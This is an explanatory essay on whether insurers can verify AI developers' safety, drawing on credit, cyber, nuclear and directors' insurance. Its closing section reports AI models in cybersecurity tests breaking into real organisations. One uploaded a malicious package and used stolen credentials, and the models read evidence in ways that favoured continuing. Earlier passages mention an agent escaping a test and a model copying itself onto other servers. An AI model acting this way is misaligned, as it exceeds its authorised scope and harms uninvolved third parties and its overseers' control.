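An insurer that tests developers carefully can attract the safe ones by offering them a lower price. But a rival can learn from that price without paying for the tests. For example, an insurer spends $1.5 million testing a developer and plans to recover the money over three years. The tests suggest that claims will average $2 million a year, so it charges $2.5 million. A rival sees the price, guesses that the tests went well, and offers the same cover for $2.2 million the next year. If the developer switches, the first insurer has recovered only $500,000 of what it spent on testing.

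The economic model in *Dynamic Prevention in Short Term Insurance Contracts* has a similar result for safety improvements. The insurer delays paying for them because it knows that its customer could switch to a rival once they are in place.

A single insurer would not have this problem. Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, modelled a market where one customer's precautions affect other customers' risks, and found that a monopoly insurer can bring about the level of prevention that is best for society, even with imperfect information. But if a monopoly's checks were poor, its customers could not switch to a more careful insurer.

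Insurers can also avoid studying a risk by refusing to cover it. In the earlier example, halving the chance of the $100 billion disaster saves the insurer $150,000 a year, before the cost of any tests. Excluding the disaster saves $300,000 and requires no tests. The insurer might have to lower its premium, but probably not by much if the developer never wanted to pay for that cover. CSIS calls the recent spread of exclusions "regulating by withdrawal", because insurers are leaving AI risks uncovered when they could be setting standards for them.

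### What capital rules can fix

Capital rules make insurers take rare losses more seriously than the calculations above suggest. Trout argues that insurers have to study rare events because they must hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss. He expects this to make them examine their customers more closely, especially where policies are large or many claims could arrive together. If an insurer's capital falls too far, regulators can intervene and eventually take control, so its managers have their own reasons to fear a huge claim.

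Capital is also expensive. Suppose the insurer has to hold $300 million against the developer's policy, and its investors expect to earn 8 percent a year on it:

$300 million × 0.08 = $24 million

The capital costs far more than the $2.8 million of expected claims. That cost helps explain why, according to Trout's conversations with insurers, AI catastrophe cover with a limit of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. If good safety evidence persuaded the regulator that the insurer needed only $200 million of capital, the insurer would save $8 million a year, which would give it a strong reason to collect evidence about rare disasters.

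The rules have the most effect on losses that arrive together. The insurer with 1,000 hospitals using one model has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion, well within the range it must prepare for. The rules also limit price competition, since an insurer that sells cover cheaply must still hold the capital behind it. European reinsurers have to meet the same standard, so if an insurer passes a large risk to one of them, the reinsurer must hold capital against it.

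But a disaster with a 0.1 percent chance each year, or once in 1,000 years on average, is rare enough to fall outside the standard by itself. If the insurer covered ten developers with separate risks of this size, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 percent, and it would have to plan for a $300 million payment, but still not for $100 billion. Capital rules protect the insurer's ability to pay what it has promised. They do nothing about harm above the limit or harm that nobody can sue for. The cheapest way to satisfy them may be to exclude the disaster from coverage.

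### When insurance reduces harm, according to Trout

Trout tries to explain why insurance makes some industries safer and others more careless. He says he finished this research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

He first asks whether companies already take too little care, because insurance can improve safety only if they do. He then asks whether insurers would do enough to offset the carelessness that insurance encourages.

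Trout sees the most room for improvement where catastrophes hurt people other than the company's customers. If a coding tool keeps breaking its customers' software, they will stop buying it. But if a model under test copies itself onto other companies' servers and commits crimes there, the victims can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. AI developers are also racing for market share, and each would rather let a rival pay for safety research that benefits everyone. Their founders tend to be optimistic, and no developer has long experience of managing rare disasters.

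Trout is less worried that leading developers would be unable to pay for an accident. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion bill could bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic now has enough money to pay such a bill several times over. His case for insurance therefore depends mainly on insurers being more patient and cautious than developers.

Whether insurers would use that advantage depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Large policies justify careful inspections, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more attention. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can sell a little cover and learn from the claims whether its price was right. It can't do this with catastrophes, so it has to study how they might happen. Specialist insurers know their industry better than general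 ones. Trout particularly favours mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, because each member pays for the others' accidents and so wants them to be careful.

Insurers also have to identify a risk before they can price it. Trout finds that they handle known but uncertain risks fairly well and handle risks they have not considered badly. He suggests requiring AI insurers to search for new threats, perhaps with the government's help.

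Trout expects a badly designed insurance law to achieve almost nothing. The table compares it with the law he recommends.

| Feature | Law Trout expects to fail | Law Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few leading developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including minor ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
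| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers cannot exclude the named risks |
| Who can provide it | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captives |

Under the weaker law, several insurers would probably compete for customers, exclude the worst disasters and wait to see what claims arrived. The largest developers would insure themselves. Under the recommended law, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell enough cover. Trout doubts they would offer much more than $500 million. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and if they did not, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly. Either arrangement would probably create a single insurer specialising in AI catastrophes.

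That insurer would have much stronger reasons to investigate than one selling a $300 million policy with exclusions. But outsiders might find it hard to trust its findings. OpenAI would want a mutual to find dangerous flaws in Google's models, since OpenAI would share the cost of an accident. Both companies would also want the mutual to keep quiet about the flaws, since a scandal could damage the whole industry. Trout suggests developers could lend their engineers to the mutual, which would help it understand the models but make it less independent.

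Trout himself warns that a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping safety standards low. Where victims must prove negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so low standards across the industry would make negligence harder to prove. The insurer might even oppose research that would raise standards. This is one reason Trout wants developers to be liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent.

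### Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will learn too little about individual developers to make them safer. Companies can hide most AI incidents, and insurers may learn little about new systems from records of old ones. Few insurers have the staff to examine a model. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, so an insurer may not know which ones to require. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to set premiums mainly by a company's size and industry, as cyber insurers have often done.

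An insurer could profit by charging similar companies the same premium, without knowing which of them are careful. Suppose it covers 100 companies and expects $200 million of claims in total. If it charges each company $2.5 million, it collects $250 million. But a company that halves its own risk still pays the same premium, so it has little reason to show the insurer what it has done.

Trout replies that evidence about AI is easier to get than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which they couldn't do with a nuclear plant. An insurer that can't measure how much a safeguard helps can still require it, for instance by refusing to cover an agent with no protection against hidden instructions.

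His other reply is that even crude premiums discourage recklessness. If the premium rises with the number of people using a model, a developer has a reason not to release it too widely too soon. This is a good answer to the charge that insurance would do nothing for safety. But a premium based on size and industry contains almost no information about the developer's safeguards, so it is not reliable evidence of safety.

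Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that make companies report AI incidents and test their systems, though they concede that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Their best argument is that relying on insurers can delay such laws. The United States did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, which they blame partly on officials who had hoped insurers would collect the data. Trout also supports disclosure laws, so the two sides disagree more about how much insurers would add than about what the government should do.

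Their dispute continues an older one. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered Ben-Shahar and Logue in 2022, arguing that most of what insurers call loss prevention only limits the carelessness that insurance causes. A driver with a deductible is more careful than one with full cover, but not necessarily more careful than one with no insurance. As Trout recounts, they also argued that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety, because rivals can take the customers who benefit from it.

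Ben-Shahar and Logue's best reply is that insurers often know things their customers do not. A factory owner may not know which of ten precautions would prevent the most injuries, but an insurer that has handled thousands of claims can tell them and offer a discount for adopting it. This reply is weaker for frontier AI, where the developer knows its models better than any insurer does. Even if Abraham and Schwarcz are right about safety, the insurer's information may still have value, because an insurer that only wants to stop its customers from becoming careless has to find out what they are doing.

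### What an insurer would look for

An insurer has the strongest incentive to get accurate information about frequent failures that lead to claims. It would want to know how often the hospital group's agent makes a harmful booking, whether staff check the agent's work, and whether the safety filter that earned a discount is still on. A mistake about any of these would cost the insurer money fairly soon. It would also want to know about faults in a widely used model if it already insured many of the model's users and could get access to test the model.

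An insurer would also have some interest in near misses, security and containment, though less than in its own losses. It might pay to learn why an agent escaped from a test, because another escape could lead to a claim. Its interest would fade once it knew enough to set a price, and it might stop investigating even if the worst possible outcome were still unclear.

An insurer would have almost no reason to investigate weapons-related abilities that its policy excludes, harms whose victims will never sue, or dangers that will appear only in later models. It would also neglect the difference between a disaster that exhausts its policy and one a hundred times larger. Some of these issues matter most to the public, and a government or an independent evaluator would have to pay to investigate them.

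Outsiders who judged developers by their premiums could be badly wrong. Suppose Developer A is the company from the earlier example, and Developer B has slightly more ordinary accidents but no chance of causing a catastrophe. Both policies have a $300 million limit and no deductible.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $50 million of harm | 5% | 6% |
| Chance of $100 billion of harm | 0.1% | None |
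| Insurer's average yearly cost | $2.8 million | $3 million |
| Society's average yearly cost | $102.5 million | $3 million |

An insurer that knew all these figures and charged in proportion to its expected claims would charge Developer B more. The premiums would be accurate for the insurer, but anyone who used them to choose the safer developer would wrongly choose Developer A.

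## How insurers have performed as verifiers

In theory, insurers look hardest at the risks that could soon cost them money. Their record in trade credit, cyber, nuclear, and directors' and officers' insurance gives some idea of how far they do so.

### How well credit insurers predict default

Trade credit insurers ought to be good at predicting which buyers will fail, since buyers fail often and the insurers soon hear about it. But insurers keep the grades they give buyers confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare those grades with which buyers failed.

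*Statistical Learning of Trade Credit Insurance Network Data* (Yoo, Tseung and Fung, 2025) uses unusually detailed records from an Asian insurer that dominates its domestic market. The records cover 294,272 insured links between a seller and a buyer from 2015 to 2020, and include 6,717 claims, or about one for every 44 links.

The researchers could not see any insurer's rating system, so they built their own model. They fitted it to data from 2015 to 2019 and tested it on the 55,389 links from 2020. A basic version used facts such as a buyer's age, size and industry. A fuller version also used each company's claims history, which cut the forecasting error by 14 to 19 percent. Adding data on who else each company traded with made the forecasts slightly worse.

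The fuller model predicted totals well. In one sample, sellers had yet to report 218 claims at the end of 2019, and the model's estimate was 237. An insurer can therefore set aside roughly the right amount of money without knowing which buyers will fail.

Buyers also differed greatly in ways that age, size and industry did not explain, which suggests that a credit insurer can learn something useful from management accounts and payment reports. Policies covering a single buyer produced more claims than policies covering many, which Yoo and colleagues think may reflect adverse selection. Insurers who charge extra for single-buyer policies seem justified in doing so.

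However, the study tested the researchers' model, not the insurer's judgement. Its data also leave out every buyer the insurer refused to cover, so they cannot show whether those refusals were right.

Even a good grading system would cut cover on many sound buyers, because most buyers pay. Suppose that 250 of an insurer's 10,000 buyers will default this year. The insurer spots 80 percent of them, and wrongly suspects 10 percent of the others:

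Correct cuts: 250 × 0.8 = 200

Mistaken cuts: 9,750 × 0.1 = 975

Only 17 percent of the buyers that lose their cover would have defaulted. A supplier still learns something from a cut, because the chance of default was 2.5 percent before the supplier heard of it.

This result may suit the insurer. At the rate of 0.2 percent in Allianz Trade's example, it earns £200 for covering a £100,000 sale and pays £90,000 if the buyer defaults, so it can afford to turn away many good buyers to avoid one bad one. Suppliers and buyers bear most of the cost when it turns away a good buyer.

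### Whether a cut can cause the failure it predicts

A cut in cover may also look like an accurate prediction because it helped to cause the default. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to compare buyers that lost cover for reasons unrelated to their own finances with buyers in similar financial health that kept it. For example, an insurer might cut its limits in Spain because it had lost money in Italy.

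*Loss Shocks in Export Credit Insurance Markets* was the first study of how a private credit insurer's claims affect the amount and price of the cover it sells. It used data from one of the three largest insurers, but the data describe trade between countries, so they cannot show whether a particular buyer failed after losing its cover.

There is better evidence that credit insurance affects trade as a whole. The ESRB cites research by the economist Koen van der Veer in which each euro of insured exports was associated with about €1.30 of total exports. Cover seems to support some trade beyond the sales it insures, and losing it could plausibly hurt a company that needs its suppliers' credit. During the financial crisis, CFO magazine reported that some companies had failed because they lost cover, but there was no way to tell how they would have done with it.

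The pandemic was an unusual test of insurers' forecasts. Atradius cut its total exposure by 8.6 percent in 2020, partly because it had become more selective, and Coface cut its exposure by around 10 percent. European insolvencies fell that year, although analysts had expected a wave of them. The ESRB attributes the fall to government support for companies. The insurers may have judged correctly how weak their buyers were but underestimated how much governments would do to save them.

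### Greensill

Greensill was a finance company that paid suppliers' invoices early and later collected the money from the suppliers' customers. It packaged many of these debts into notes and sold them to investors, including funds run by Credit Suisse. Investors took some comfort from trade credit insurance, which was supposed to pay if the companies that owed the money did not.

*Credit Suisse Virtuoso SICAV-SIF v Insurance Australia Limited* (Thawley, 2026), a procedural ruling in Australia's Federal Court, describes how an agency called BCC Trade Credit issued the policies to Greensill companies on behalf of Insurance Australia Limited, part of the insurer IAG. After Greensill collapsed in March 2021, Insurance Australia denied that the policies were valid or that BCC had been authorised to issue them.

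The investors relied on other people's checks. They trusted Greensill to arrange the insurance, and the insurer had left the underwriting to an agency. The court asked expert witnesses whether a competent investor, without taking any steps of its own, would have let Greensill arrange the insurance. The defendants argued that Credit Suisse was partly to blame for its own losses.

In June or July 2020, a Tokio Marine company learned of an "underwriting incident" involving BCC's head of trade credit, according to Insurance Business' *Federal Court keeps Greensill trade credit database copy confidential in privilege ruling*. This warning came at least eight months before the collapse. Greensill's investors later accused the broker Marsh of misrepresenting the cover and failing to disclose important developments, according to Insurance Business' *Marsh loses important anti-anti-suit over Greensill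 $7 billion lawsuit*.

Greensill also shows what losing cover can do. The Lawyer Mag's *Insurer IAG settles one front of the Greensill legal war* calls the decision not to renew the insurance "the first domino". Greensill tried and failed to restore the cover, then filed for insolvency. Its business could not survive without insurance, so the decision very probably hastened its end. But a finance company with sound loans would have had a better chance of finding another insurer.

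The dispute grew into eleven lawsuits claiming more than A$7 billion, all of which have ended. In May 2026 IAG settled with Greensill's own bank over claims with a face value of about A$4 billion, and said the cost would not materially affect its finances. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Australia Settles in Greensill Federal Court Case* (2026) reports both figures. In September IAG agreed to settle Credit Suisse's A$2.8 billion claim, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Australia Group Settles $2B Credit Suisse Lawsuit Over Greensill Collapse* (2026). Wood's *IAG settles final Greensill proceeding* (2026) reports that the last case, brought by the investment firm White Oak, ended in October on confidential terms.

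The case for relying on insurers is that they pay for their mistakes. But in the Greensill case, the broker Marsh, not the insurers named on the policies, is paying most of the Credit Suisse settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Marsh picks up the biggest share of Greensill bill*). Because the parties settled, the public may never learn whether the policies were valid or how carefully BCC had checked the risks.

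The Greensill case shows that "fully insured" means little until someone has read the policy, not that credit insurers are bad at judging buyers. A hospital choosing an AI booking agent because the vendor has insurance should ask who issued the policy, what it excludes and when it ends. If an agency arranged the cover, the hospital should also ask the insurer to confirm it.

### First Brands

First Brands, an American car parts maker, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with more than $10 billion in debts. It had raised money by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to finance companies. Investigators then looked into whether it had sold some invoices more than once.

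It is unclear how much of the loss fell on credit insurers, so the case is weaker evidence about their performance than Greensill is. The alleged problem, duplicate sales of invoices, was also different. First Brands sold to large retailers that could afford to pay, so an insurer that examined only those retailers would have found little wrong. Detecting a duplicate sale required checking the invoices and asking the retailers what they owed and to whom.

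An AI insurer could make a similar mistake. It could test a model thoroughly and find it safe without noticing that the developer had given its customers a different version.

### What cyber insurers asked

Cyber insurers have mostly relied on what applicants write on a form. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) studied the policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. The questionnaires covered a company's technology, its security policies and the data it held, but included little about the security of its suppliers.

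Some insurers charged a flat rate regardless of a company's answers. Others adjusted the price for revenue and industry, and only the more sophisticated insurers considered specific security measures. A company's answers on a long form could therefore have little effect on the price it paid.

Ransomware changed what insurers needed to know about applicants. When insurers worried mainly about stolen personal data, they asked how many customer records a company kept. But ransomware locks a company's computers until the company pays, so a factory with few customer records could still have a huge claim. When claims surged in 2020 and 2021, insurers began to ask in much more detail about backups, multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders. Some refused to cover companies without these protections. More insurers than before also scanned applicants' systems from outside.

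These changes gave insurers more to verify, but they still relied on applicants to answer many of the new questions honestly, as Travelers learned from International Control Services.

### Whether cyber insurers judged the risk well

Insurers often measure their results by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. According to Trout, they usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack caused about $60 million of insured losses and NotPetya caused about $3 billion, yet the American cyber insurance industry had a loss ratio of only 32.4 percent. Trout takes this as a sign that cyber insurers had priced such attacks well.

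Cyber insurers were also lucky that some of the losses fell on other insurers. Merck's $1.4 billion claim, for instance, went to its property insurers. Cyber insurers' low loss ratio that year is therefore weak evidence that they could have paid for the whole attack.

Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected computers and gave criminals new ways to frighten people into clicking on links. Insurers had not foreseen this, and almost no one else had either. But ransomware was already growing before the pandemic, so insurers had some warning of at least part of the problem.

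The ratios have since returned to about their earlier level, but better security may not be the main reason. Suppose an insurer pays $70 million of claims on $100 million of premiums, a ratio of 70 percent. If it raises its prices by 75 percent and its customers have exactly the same losses the next year, the ratio falls to 40 percent:

$70 million ÷ $175 million = 40 percent

Insurers raised their prices quickly during the surge. They also limited or excluded coverage for many catastrophic losses. Trout acknowledges that good results across the whole market are weak evidence that insurers can tell a careful customer from a careless one.

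*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (Marsh McLennan Cyber Risk Analytics Center, 2023) compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their later cyber claims. Companies that used automated tools to keep their systems securely configured were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Insurers had made multi-factor authentication almost compulsory, but even companies that used it for all their important data and accounts were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident.

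So the answers on a form can help predict claims, but insurers may have put too much weight on the wrong ones. The study cannot separate the effect of each security measure, because companies with one good measure tend to have others. The companies also described their own security, so some probably exaggerated.

That weakness would matter less to an insurer than to a regulator. An insurer can set a price knowing only that companies with a certain tool have fewer claims, but a regulator deciding whether every company should buy the tool needs to know whether the tool itself reduces claims.

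### How nuclear inspections affect insurance

American nuclear plants have two main insurers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) covers harm to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies that run the plants, covers damage to the plants and some of the cost of replacing their electricity when they have to shut down.

The same companies fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches operators at work, questions managers and examines equipment. INPO then gives the plant an overall grade.

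NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a plant money. A poor grade is also embarrassing, because INPO shares the grades with the heads of the other companies, who know that an accident at the worst plant could cost them all money and turn the public against nuclear power.

INPO keeps its grades from the public. It argues that staff would be much less frank with inspectors if their remarks could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Managers might also put their effort into disputing the grade instead of fixing the plant. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1992, when it ruled that the government could withhold safety reports that INPO had voluntarily provided in confidence.

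Secrecy probably helps inspectors learn more. But people who live near a plant cannot find out how INPO graded it, and researchers cannot easily check whether plants with low grades had more problems later.

ANI also inspects nuclear plants itself. Its staff nuclear engineers give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, and with an INPO safety index that is usually private.

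The agreement among the three inspectors is some of the best evidence that insurers can distinguish safer companies from more dangerous ones. But the inspectors read the same reports and look for the same faults, so they may agree because they share the same blind spots. Evidence that ANI's ratings predicted later accidents would be stronger, but serious accidents are far too rare to test that.

### Whether the inspections made plants safer

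American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began its work. A typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, each a sign that something had gone wrong, and about one a year in 1990.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO or the insurers. The regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Operators also gained experience and had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle plant earns nothing. Every American company with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there were no similar plants outside it for comparison.

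Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that INPO needed the regulator's help. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner then took the problem more seriously, and senior managers left after INPO pressed the board for changes.

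Insurers' estimates of the risk of a meltdown have a more mixed record than Trout suggests. He cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected an accident damaging a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

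The record since then points the other way. The United States has had about 100 reactors for most of the past 45 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years in total:

At the insurers' rate: 4,500 ÷ 400 ≈ 11 accidents

At the government report's rate: 4,500 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.2 accidents

No American commercial reactor has had such an accident since Three Mile Island. Plants may have become so much safer that the old rate no longer applied, which would be a success for INPO, the regulator or both, or the insurers may have overestimated the risk from the start. Premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so inferring the insurer's risk estimate from its premium can easily overstate that estimate.

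Either way, the insurers were right to doubt the official estimate in 1981, and their caution cost them nothing because the plants had to buy the cover even if it was overpriced. An insurer can stay in business for many years while charging too much, but its prices then don't measure the danger accurately.

### Directors' and officers' insurance

Insurers that sell directors' and officers' cover have good reason to monitor the companies that buy it, because one fraud can lead to a very large claim.

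For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the American market for directors' and officers' liability insurance, including underwriters, brokers and lawyers. They found that insurers did not monitor how companies were run once a policy had started, and did little to control legal costs after a shareholder sued.

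Insurers tried to judge companies before selling them a policy. They studied published accounts and share prices, and their underwriters met senior managers. Many underwriters told Baker and Griffith that they paid close attention to a company's culture and the character of its leaders. They might notice, for instance, that nobody dared to contradict the chief executive.

The insurers used their view of a company to set the price of its cover, but they rarely asked it to change anything. A company with an overbearing chief executive might pay more and carry on as before. Baker and Griffith concluded that managers bought the insurance largely to protect themselves and had little interest in an insurer that would supervise them.

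The way companies buy this insurance also weakens insurers' incentive to monitor. A large company usually buys its cover in layers from several insurers. If ten insurers each provide $20 million of a $200 million programme, one that paid for careful monitoring would mostly be saving money for the other nine.

Insurers had already judged companies' managers, but shareholders could not see the result. Baker and Griffith wanted public companies to disclose how much of the insurance they bought and what they paid for it, so that investors could see when an insurer charged one company far more than a similar one, and ask why.

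The research relies on interviews, which show only what people in the market said they did, and the market may have changed since 2007. The study also does not show how accurate the underwriters' judgements of character were. But it casts serious doubt on the assumption that an insurer facing large claims will keep watching its customers, because these insurers faced such claims and did not.

### Which of these cases AI developers resemble

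The nuclear insurers checked most closely, even though they had the fewest accidents to learn from. Frequent claims help an insurer correct its mistakes, but they do not make it inspect the companies it insures. How much an insurer could lose and how much access it has to the company seem to matter more.

| Who is insured or assessed | How often losses occur | Insurer's stake | What the insurer can see | Outside standards |
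|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in trade credit | Often | Most of each unpaid debt, but it can cut cover quickly | Accounts and payment reports | Accounting rules and audits |
| Companies with cyber cover | Often | Kept down by limits and exclusions | Questionnaires, scans and some tests | Several competing standards |
| Nuclear plants | Very rarely | Large, and shared by the plants' owners through their mutual | Regular inspections inside the plant | A government regulator and INPO |
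| Companies with directors' and officers' cover | Occasionally | Split among several insurers | Public accounts and meetings with managers | Accounting and securities law |
| Businesses using AI agents | Fairly often, and mostly small | Up to tens of millions of dollars | The business's own logs and tests of its agent | A few new standards |
| Leading AI developers | Ordinary claims already, but no catastrophe yet | Tiny compared with a catastrophe | Mostly what the developer chooses to show | No common format for risk reports |

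Businesses that use AI agents look most like cyber insurance customers. They have enough accidents for insurers to learn from, and many need the cover. An AI insurer could avoid some of the cyber insurers' early mistakes by testing agents instead of relying on questionnaires, and checking which safeguards are associated with fewer claims.

An insurer could also monitor how customers behave during the policy. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. The drivers who agreed were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer still. A business that shared its AI agent's logs might become more careful for the same reason.

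Insurance for leading AI developers today looks much more like directors' and officers' cover than nuclear insurance. These developers are often compared to nuclear plants because there are few of them and an accident could be catastrophic, but OpenAI and Anthropic buy limited policies that cover a small part of their potential losses, and insurers have little power to inspect either company. An insurer in that position will probably form a rough opinion of the risk, reflect it in the premium and leave the developer alone.

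Research on pollution insurance also suggests that a larger stake matters. Trout reports that insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made companies more careful. Insurance against small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes made companies more careless. This fits the contrast between nuclear insurers and those that cover directors.

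Larger insurance policies alone would not make AI developers comparable to nuclear operators. Nuclear operators must admit government inspectors, who can shut a plant down. They also share their worst problems with one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They give up less competitive advantage by sharing than AI developers would, because every plant sells much the same electricity.

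A reactor also changes slowly, so an inspection can remain useful for a couple of years. INPO's timetable would not work for a developer that releases several models a year. Trout and colleagues expect an insurer's advantage from private claims data to shrink quickly in AI. Allianz Trade, by contrast, can draw on decades of payment records. An AI insurer that inspected a developer once and then relied on its files would soon know little more than its competitors.

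## What happens to incident data after an insurer receives it

AI systems change quickly, so an insurer needs a steady supply of new incident reports. Outsiders benefit only if the insurer shares what it learns. People at several points between the developer and the public can withhold a report, often for good reasons.

### Where a report can stop

If a developer's coding agent deletes part of a customer's database, someone at the developer first has to notice. Trout and colleagues point out that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. The customer might not discover the missing records for weeks, if at all.

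The developer then has to decide whether to tell its insurer. Many policies require notice only of claims and events likely to lead to a claim, and English courts have interpreted "likely" as a chance of at least 50 percent. If the developer restores the database from a backup within an hour, the customer probably won't sue, so the developer does not have to report the incident. The insurer would still want to know, because the next customer might not have a backup.

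Developers may also worry about how an insurer will use their data. Joerg Proeve, a former executive at a cyber insurance agency, writes in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that policyholders fear insurers will use their internal data against them in disputes over cover. For example, an insurer might later cite the logs a developer gave it as a reason not to pay a claim.

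Insurers sometimes prefer not to look for weaknesses in a customer's network. Proeve explains that an insurer that finds one and does nothing about it may be liable for the result. An AI insurer would face the same risk if its testers found a flaw that nobody knew how to fix.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. The log of the deletion might contain the customer's data, the developer's confidential instructions to its model, or details of an unfixed security flaw. An insurer could sign a confidentiality agreement to get the full log, but the agreement would stop it from passing the log on. If the insurer removed everything sensitive, other developers might not be able to tell what had gone wrong.

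Finally, the insurer may want to keep the information from its rivals. If its claims show that one model deletes files far more often than another, it can charge more to cover the riskier model while its competitors go on charging too little. Even a few months of this advantage could be enough to win a good customer.

### How lawyers changed cyber investigations

In the United States, people who sue a company can make it hand over relevant documents. A report that blames an accident on a skipped safety test would greatly help their case. Legal privilege protects some documents, including many lawyer-client communications and material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the investigators after an accident, hoping that privilege will cover the findings.

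*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects cyber investigations, drawing on interviews with 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people who worked in insurance. After a cyberattack, an insured company usually calls its insurer's hotline. A law firm typically answers, recommends an investigator from the insurer's approved list, and oversees the work. The insurer pays the fees, often at a discount of around 30 percent.

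Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports. One said about three-quarters of cases used to produce a written report, but after a court ruling about a data breach at the bank Capital One, at most a quarter did. Investigators also learned to keep their opinions out of emails. One said they would never criticise a client's security in writing, even if its password was "passw0rd". Another described a long argument with lawyers over whether a report could call a server vulnerable.

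One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5 percent of claims. At that rate, an insurer with 1,000 claims a year could learn which safeguards had failed from fewer than 50 reports, even though it had paid for many of the investigations.

Most insurers accepted this because they thought a damaging report could help people sue the policyholder, the same reason Schwarcz and Wolff give in their warning about AI. The insurer may save money on the current claim, but it goes without a document that might have prevented several later ones. A minority of underwriters objected strongly that they could not learn which safeguards worked.

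Companies may also lose legal privilege over a report if they send it to an insurer or regulator, according to legal guidance on JD Supra. Insurers would find a report's technical findings and recommendations most useful, but the guidance says courts are less likely to protect a report full of them.

The interviews do not show how many attacks better reports would have prevented, and some of the lawyers thought spoken advice worked just as well. But an insurer can't easily compare hundreds of conversations, and the people who took part may have left by the time it tries.

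Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers ask for written reports on minor incidents, since few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits. An AI insurer could request such reports on the hospital group's booking mistakes with little legal risk.

A law could give incident data stronger protection. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers came to dominate cyber investigations partly by offering confidentiality. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) describes the researchers' proposal for a legal privilege that a company would keep even if it shared its findings. The privilege would cover the company's response to an attack, but not records of its earlier security. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could give its insurer a frank accident report that people suing the developer could not obtain, though they could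 still obtain records of the tests it ran before releasing the model.

Victims would lose some evidence under such a law, so Woods and colleagues suggest that it could also require companies to collect and share certain facts about each incident.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Anthropic's incidents show that a typical notice clause might add little. The company's insurance policies are private, so this comparison assumes a liability policy that requires prompt notice of claims and of events likely to lead to them.

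On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. By 24 July it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

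In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems.

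The victims could plausibly have sued, so the clause would probably have required Anthropic to tell its insurer soon after 24 July. Anthropic could not have reported the break-ins in April, because it did not yet know about them. Its insurer might have heard a few days before the public, but would have had no duty to tell anyone. The victims' own insurers could not have helped sooner either, because the victims had not noticed the break-ins.

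An early report could also have misled the insurer about the cause. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly said it thought its targets were simulated. In September Anthropic acknowledged relying too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

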